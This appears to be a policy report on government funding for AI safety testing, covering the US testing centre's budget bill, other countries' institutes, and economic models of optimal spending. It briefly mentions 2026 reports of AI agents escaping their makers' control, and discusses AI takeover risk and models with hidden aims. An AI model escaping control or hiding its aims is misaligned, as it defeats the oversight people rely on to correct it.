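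Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reported that in June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to make the centre permanent. The bill, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" for all the work the bill would require. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

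Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, also wanted more than $20 million but did not want the figure to endanger the bill. Obernolte withdrew a second amendment that would have removed the bill's limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. Both men said they would settle the numbers before the bill reached the full House. In July, Obernolte was still arguing for a larger sum.

If the bill became law, a Commerce secretary could no longer abolish the centre or give it a different job without going back to Congress. That would make it easier to recruit staff and to persuade companies to share unreleased models. The bill would also help the centre's funding comply with a House rule against appropriating money for programmes that no law has authorised. The House usually waives this rule, and Congress has funded the centre since 2024 without an authorisation, so this benefit would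 be small.

Like the 1951 law on civil defence shelters, the bill would provide no money. Even Obernolte's $100 million would only have raised the amount that supporters could cite when asking appropriators for money.

The bill could even make it harder for the centre to get the $28 million that the administration has requested for 2027. The bill would authorise $20 million, so an appropriator who opposed the request could point out that the centre's own supporters had settled on less. Unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and a supporter would have to introduce it again.

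Obernolte has been working on a second route with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), would put the centre in the same law as new rules for the most advanced models. Roll Call noted that the draft would also override many state AI laws. That gives AI companies a reason to support the whole package and opponents of federal control a reason to block it, including the centre, which hardly anyone objects to.

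### New names and missing directors

The centre has had three names in three years. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By November 2026, press reports called it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump began using "super intelligence" as his term for AI. NIST's general page on AI is now also titled *Super intelligence* (2017). Obernolte's bill would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

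Britain also replaced "safety" with "security" in AISI's name, but the institute kept its budget, so a change of name need not do much damage. The United States changed its centre's purpose as well. The 2027 request describes the centre's work partly as testing for threats, including cyber and biological ones, and partly as helping American companies achieve "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". These aims can conflict. For example, publishing an evaluation that found an American model easier to misuse than a Chinese one would serve the first aim but hurt the second.

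The centre has also lacked steady leadership. Its first director left in February 2025. According to ABC News, the government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. Each departure leaves the centre without someone whose main job is to explain to appropriators what it would do with more money.

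The centre had also stopped publishing its evaluations by August, when members of Congress began asking why. This is a problem for the budget request, which measures the centre's success by the number of evaluations it publishes. Some findings may need to stay secret, for instance if they would show criminals how to misuse a model, but the centre had published evaluations before and could summarise the rest for legislators in private.

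In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the claim. Critics feared that political appointees would soften or hide findings that embarrassed AI companies. Others thought the centre would gain influence and perhaps money.

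Influence in the White House would not by itself bring the centre much money. The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy has a budget of about $8 million, less than the centre's. Any real increase would still have to come from Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers from January. The new arrangement could weaken the centre's support there, because Democrats may be reluctant to give more money to an office that they believe takes instructions from the President's staff.

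### What companies asked for

Most of the visible lobbying on the centre's budget has been in its favour. In October 2024 more than 60 companies and other organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, asked Congress to make the institute permanent. OpenAI has since called for more money for it. In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other signatories wrote to House appropriators, asking them to give NIST and the centre more than they had received for 2026. The signatories included universities, the software company Workday and two technology trade associations, but none of the largest AI developers. They did not suggest an amount.

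Companies have their own reasons to want a well-funded centre. Its tests are voluntary and cost them little, and its government experts can see classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that the companies cannot. A respected federal tester also strengthens the argument that states do not need their own rules. Companies may therefore prefer a centre with more money to one with the power to block a release, though their support can still be sincere.

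There is no public figure for how much companies have spent lobbying for or against the centre, because American disclosure reports list the subjects a company raised but give only its total lobbying spending. The large sums that have been made public are for elections. In 2025 investors and technology executives set up a campaign fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Both amounts are larger than the centre's annual budget, but these groups disagree over regulation, and it is hard to find a company that has openly opposed paying for the tests.

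### Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia

Other governments have mostly started with small sums:

| Office | Began work | Money announced | Paid from |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union: AI Office | 2024 | About €46.5 million to start | Existing EU budget |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | 2024 | C$50 million over five years | New money in the 2024 budget |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | 2024 | No clear separate total | Mainly the budget of a government computing agency |
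| Australia: AI Safety Institute | 2026 | A$29.9 million to start | Industry department |

These amounts fund different kinds of work. The EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies whose general-purpose models break the rules. Much of its staff therefore does legal and administrative work. Its closest equivalent to AISI's work is a set of contracts worth about €9 million, under which outside specialists help the office assess dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control.

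The European money is the closest to a reallocation in the table, because the European Commission found it within an agreed budget. The EU sets its budget seven years at a time, so funding a new office before the next budget means taking money from existing programmes. The Commission did not make clear which digital projects would get less, and €46.5 million was too little to have a noticeable effect on most of them.

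Canada's institute receives an average of C$10 million (about US$7 million) a year, which is closer to the American centre's budget than to AISI's. A small country may not need a large testing office, since it can read what AISI publishes and concentrate on questions that AISI neglects. That works only as long as the bigger offices publish their results, and the American centre had stopped doing so by August.

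### Money after the incidents of 2026

During the summer and autumn of 2026, there were repeated reports that AI agents had escaped their makers' control, and attacks by criminals using AI increased. By early December, none of the countries compared here had clearly increased public money for AI testing in response.

The most likely candidates came too early to be responses to the main incidents. The Trump administration requested $28 million for the centre in April, and the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill in June, both before the incidents became public. Britain fixed AISI's budget in 2025. The extra £90 million that British ministers announced in 2026 was for cyber security in general. The Senate's science bill came out after the incidents, in November, but its summary treats AI as one research field among several.

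Trump's response did not include money for the centre either. In September he asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary agreement, but did not explain how the government would check that they complied. According to ABC News, he also created a Super Intelligence Force and asked his outside science advisers for a report on the risks. If the report recommends more testing, the administration could request money for it in the fiscal 2028 budget. Congress would ordinarily provide that money from October 2027, more than a year after the incidents.

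Both governments could have responded faster. Congress could have written an exception for the centre into the stopgap, as it did for ships and secure computer networks, or added $17 million to a supplemental. In Britain, the science department could have moved money to AISI from an underspending programme. The sums were small enough that neither government needed to make large cuts elsewhere first, but the incidents had not yet caused the widely visible harm that usually leads legislators to vote money within days.

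## How much to spend on AI risk, and whose budget should pay

Campaigners often contrast the about $800 billion a year that the United States spends on its armed forces with the about $0.1 billion that the world spends on AI safety, a ratio of 8,000 to 1. The military figure is, if anything, low, since the main defence appropriations act for 2026 came to $838.7 billion. The AI safety figure depends on what one counts. The British and American testing offices together get nearly $0.1 billion, excluding charitable grants and AI companies' spending on making their own models safer.

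Spending ten times as much on AI safety would cost another $0.9 billion, about a tenth of 1 percent of the military budget. The comparison shows that the extra work would be affordable, but not that it would be worth doing. The United States also spends thousands of times more on its armed forces than on looking for dangerous asteroids, which is reasonable because astronomers have already found nearly all the largest ones that pass near Earth. To justify moving $1 billion from the Pentagon, advocates would have to show that the next billion spent on AI safety would prevent more harm than the last billion spent on defence.

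### Jones's estimate

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, is the best-known attempt to work out the right amount. It starts with the value that American agencies put on preventing one death when they write safety rules, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000).

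In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. The risk arises once, at the end of a decade. The person should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this gives:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

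Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones makes a rough estimate using 0.01 for effectiveness, 1 percent for the risk, and 180 for the value of life, because $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying the three gives 1.8 percent.

The full model replaces the rough figure for effectiveness with a curve. At most half of the 1 percent risk can be removed, however much anyone spends. Spending the equivalent of one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, and a second year's GDP would remove half of what was left. Jones then finds that the country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The answer changes with the assumptions:

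| Assumption changed | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2 |
| Future generations count modestly | 29.5 |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the country should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

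### A problem with the units

The baseline result conflicts with the $10 million value of a life. At that value, removing the whole 1 percent risk is worth $100,000 to each person, or about 12 percent of GDP a year for ten years. Yet in the baseline, people pay 15.8 percent a year to remove only a third of the risk.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones measures the cost of safety spending in decades of income but the value of a life in years of consumption, so he uses 180 where he should use 18. This makes the benefits look ten times too large compared with the costs.

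With consistent units, the best level of spending is zero in the baseline and in every other case in the table except the last, where it is about 2.7 percent of GDP. Spending becomes worthwhile in the baseline only if the risk is above roughly 2.4 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was higher, at 5 or 10 percent depending on the question. At 5 percent, the best level in the corrected model is about 8 percent of GDP a year.

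The model can support very large budgets, but only for people who think the risk is well above 1 percent or who give weight to future generations. Jones's comparison with Covid-19 does not justify such budgets for everyone else. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP in limiting a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 percent, but Jones acknowledges that this may not have been the right amount.

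Campaigners have repeated the original result. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) used it to argue that spending should rise more than a thousandfold (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). The post converts "1-8% of GDP" into $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year, although 8 percent of GDP would be about $2.3 trillion.

### What a $10 billion programme would have to achieve

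Governments are not about to spend 8 percent of GDP on AI safety, so a more practical question is whether a much smaller programme would be worth its cost. Break-even analysis calculates how much a programme would have to reduce the danger to justify its cost. Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026), a page on a public discussion site, describes a study that applied this method to a major national investment in trustworthy AI research, under various assumptions about risks, benefits and costs.

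The United States has about 340 million people, and at $10 million each their lives are worth $3,400 trillion. A $10 billion programme to prevent a catastrophe that kills everyone therefore breaks even if it lowers the probability of that catastrophe by 1 in 340,000.

On Jones's baseline assumptions, the first $10 billion would lower the probability of an AI catastrophe by only about 1 in 830,000. That would save around 400 American lives on average, at $25 million each, so the programme would fail the cost-benefit test. But the catastrophe would kill people everywhere, and if the government counted all of them, the same programme would save nearly 10,000 lives at about $1 million each and pass easily. Governments rarely value foreign lives as much as those of their own citizens, which is a reason for several countries to share the cost.

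Jones's curve may also underestimate how useful the first dollars spent would be. It treats the first billion as hardly more useful than the hundredth, but a competent agency would fund its best projects first. If the first $10 billion were two and a half times as effective as the curve assumes, the benefits would cover the cost even counting only American lives. But that money might achieve nothing if nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI safe.

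The programme could pass this test and still not be the best use of the money, because some health charities can save a life in a poor country for roughly $5,000.

Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending to guard against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. Longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the distant future, often reach the same conclusion by counting the many people who might never be born. Shulman and Thornley object that one prominent version of this argument would also require people alive today to make extreme sacrifices. A democratic government could not adopt such a policy, but it could compare costs and benefits for its own citizens, as it already does for roads and medicines.

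In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026, first released in 2025) imagine a planner acting for humanity as a whole, who weighs the wealth that advanced AI could bring against the chance that AI takes over and people die out. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) In their main case, extra wealth adds less and less to well-being, so even enormous riches can't make up for a modest risk of extinction. The planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might prefer not to build the technology if some risk remained. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. The case for funding a particular programme still depends on how well it reduces the risk.

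A government can also justify some spending without considering extinction. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects frequent accidents as companies connect AI agents to complicated systems such as power grids and supply chains. Jackson and David Frelinger earlier described plausible accidents costing from millions to billions of dollars. A country that limits the damage would keep more of AI's benefits, and might overtake one that adopted it sooner. These losses are much easier to estimate than the probability of extinction, though companies have their own reasons to prevent many of them.

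### The defence budget

The Pentagon has by far the most money. One percent of its 2026 appropriation is about $8.4 billion, more than 800 times what the American testing centre gets. It also needs AI that does what its operators intend. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, treats misaligned AI (AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend) as a military reliability problem (CNAS 2026). It notes that in 1991 a timing error in a Patriot missile battery let through an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Such failures led the armed forces to invest in testing for decades.

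This is a good argument for testing military systems with military money. It is a weaker argument for using that money to test a chatbot that civilians use, because the Pentagon would get only part of the benefit and its generals would have other uses for the money. Moving the money to a civilian office would also mean a fight in Congress over which military programme to cut.

### Borrowing

Borrowing avoids the fight over whose budget should pay. It is also economically justified if AI makes the country much richer, because the taxpayers who repay the debt would be wealthier. At 4 percent interest, borrowing $10 billion for a programme would cost the government $400 million a year, which it could easily afford.

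But every department can make the same case for borrowing its own $10 billion, and the government already borrows heavily. If AI does not bring the expected growth, taxpayers will still owe the money. Borrowing also suits a laboratory or computing centre better than permanent staff, who need salaries every year.

### Civilian science

Civilian science agencies already fund universities, publish results and employ people who understand measurement. Companies have little reason to pay for research that helps their competitors just as much, so some useful work won't happen without public money. CNAS (2025) made this argument to the White House, noting that American firms had invested about $109 billion in AI in 2024. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) thinks government should pay for research into AI assurance (ways of checking that a system is safe) because charities can't do enough.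 It points to medical research, where it says federal money increased innovation without driving out private investment.

The New Lines Institute (2026) proposes spending $1.5 billion over five years on systems that combine machine learning with explicit logical rules, which it thinks would be reliable enough for safety-critical uses. That is $300 million a year, 30 times the testing centre's budget. The money would pay for more dependable technology, but not necessarily for anyone to check the most capable commercial models.

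The science budget is small, however. CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* puts civilian federal spending on AI research at about $3.3 billion in 2025. The National Security Commission on AI had recommended $16 billion by then. Even if agencies moved all $3.3 billion to safety, they would cover only a third of a $10 billion programme and would have to abandon AI research on medicine, weather and other subjects. Science budgets could pay for a small increase in testing, but a large increase would need money from elsewhere.

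### Making AI companies pay

AI companies create much of the risk and receive much of the profit, so there is an obvious case for charging them. Gilson reports that Jones describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company may think that slowing down alone would achieve little, so all of them keep racing. Jones has suggested taxing the specialised chips that train AI, and the revenue could fund safety research. A 1 percent charge on the $109 billion that American firms invested in 2024 would have raised over $1 billion. American drug companies already pay fees towards the review of new medicines, and nuclear plant operators pay most of the cost of their regulator.

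The companies would pass some of the cost to customers and might put some data centres abroad. A regulator funded by fees may also become reluctant to upset the companies that pay them. Congress could reduce this risk by collecting the charge as a tax and appropriating the testers' budget separately, but appropriators would then control the money again and might not spend it on testing.

Governments could instead require companies to devote some of their computing power to safety research. OpenAI promised in 2023 that over four years it would use a fifth of the computing power it had already secured to work on controlling superintelligent AI. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether companies should take this computing power from serving customers or from building more capable models. In Gan's example, a company initially uses 50 percent of its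 computing power to build more capable models, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent to serve customers.

Taking computing power from model-building delays both the better models and the release of the chips used to build them, which could then serve customers. If customers could use most of those chips as soon as they were released, a company gives up less by taking the computing power from customers now. Otherwise, model-building should contribute too. The answer also depends on how the company initially divides its computing power. According to Gan, one leading company spent at least 73 percent of its computing budget on things other than paying customers. A company like that gives up less by cutting model-building.

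In Gan's main scenario, customers give up about two months' worth of services over 18 months, mostly early on, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 51 percent. If the starting risk is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. The starting risks are assumptions, so these results illustrate how a policy might work and are not estimates of how dangerous AI is. The rule would also be hard to enforce. Inspectors can measure how many chips a company uses more easily than they can decide whether an experiment is safety research, and some safety research also makes models more capable.

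### Are hostile states a surer threat?

People who oppose taking money from defence can point to wars that have happened, while AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. Rivals may also use AI to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare for opponents with AI-enabled weapons, whatever path the technology takes. The Pentagon should do much of that work.

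This argument is strong against deep defence cuts but much weaker against moving $10 billion, about 1.2 percent of the 2026 appropriation. No one can measure how much the last $10 billion of defence spending reduces the chance of war, or how much AI research reduces the chance of extinction. The effect would also depend on what was cut, since giving up an unwanted helicopter order would do less harm than giving up ammunition during a war. The two dangers also partly overlap, because a test showing that a model can help attack a power grid is useful whether the attacker is a foreign army or the model itself.

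Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the United States could slow its most advanced AI research and stay ahead because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. That computing advantage amounts to several years, while the US lead in research is only a few months. Some people fear that safety measures would let China overtake the United States, but if Parrack is right, paying for more tests should threaten the lead even less than slowing research would, since testing needs far less computing power than training new models. Parrack assumes that slowing down would improve safety and analyzes only how it would affect the US lead.

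### Could researchers use the money?

If each additional safety researcher costs $500,000 a year, including computing, a $10 billion annual budget would pay for 20,000, far more than now work in the field. Giving the field all that money at once would probably raise salaries, fund weak projects and encourage people to relabel their existing work as safety research. Other security programmes have also had trouble putting their funding to use. Britain's cyber programme lacked the capacity to carry out all its plans, and the Pentagon's programme to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons had paid out only about a tenth of its money after three years.

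There is little direct evidence of how much money the field could absorb. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* shows that many people want to work on technology policy, but not how many could do the work well. Applicants for a policy fellowship may also know little about testing a model for hidden aims.

Governments can spend some of the money on secure laboratories and computing time while they train more staff. Safety researchers can use large amounts of computing power, and AI can increasingly do part of their work. Gan, for example, used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft. If spending doubled every year from $0.1 billion, it would pass $10 billion within seven years, and the government could stop increasing it if results were poor.

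Limited capacity is a good reason to increase funding in stages, but not to leave the American testing centre at $10 million. Congress may also need to loosen the federal pay rules that limit the centre's hiring.

Some useful measures need hardly any money. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) suggests legal protection for researchers and well-designed programmes for disclosing problems. The protection would let outside researchers look for dangerous faults with less fear of being sued by AI companies.

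### Would the military redefine safety?

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, warn that treating AI as a matter of national security can weaken the standards it has to meet. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. They note that Cold War nuclear risk analysis established how much danger society would tolerate from critical and military systems, but that governments have not agreed on a comparable limit for AI. They want the public to have a say in setting that limit.

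During a war, a commander may reasonably accept a drone that misidentifies one target in a hundred if the alternative is losing a battle, but a hospital or police force shouldn't accept the same error rate. The military may also keep test results secret, leaving outsiders unable to tell what it meant by "safe". If the military controls most of the research money, universities will tend to study the risks it cares about.

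The Patriot failures are a partial reply, because the armed forces have strong reasons to want reliable weapons and long experience of testing them. But a reliable weapon can still expose civilians to risks they never accepted. The best arrangement might be for the Pentagon to pay some of the cost while a civilian office chooses the tests, sets the limits and publishes what it can. The law would have to guarantee the office's independence, since it would find it hard to refuse the Pentagon's requests if it depended on the Pentagon for next year's money.

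### Evidence that could settle the disputes

Much of the disagreement over how much to spend is about facts. To measure how well testing works, governments could plant dangerous behaviour in a model and see whether testers with different budgets find it. If a team with $50 million found no more than a team with $10 million, that would be evidence against a larger budget. Regular reports of accidents and near misses would also show whether companies were already catching most faults themselves.

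How much new money agencies can absorb is easier to study. Agencies could publish how many good proposals they turned down, how long posts stayed empty and how much money they returned unspent. Congress could then expand programmes that were rejecting strong applications and hold back money from those struggling to hire.

The size of the risk is harder to establish. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the American government has for years required insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. Insurers would have to describe how a disaster might happen and what it would destroy. The exercise would work best for accidents similar to those insurers already know, such as a computer failure that closes ports. It could not establish the probability of human extinction, a loss that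 insurance could not cover.

Evidence can't settle how much a government should value foreigners or people not yet born, or how much risk it may impose on its citizens. These value judgments can affect a break-even calculation as much as the facts do. For example, a $10 billion programme is about 24 times as valuable if the government counts benefits to the whole world instead of only to its own citizens.
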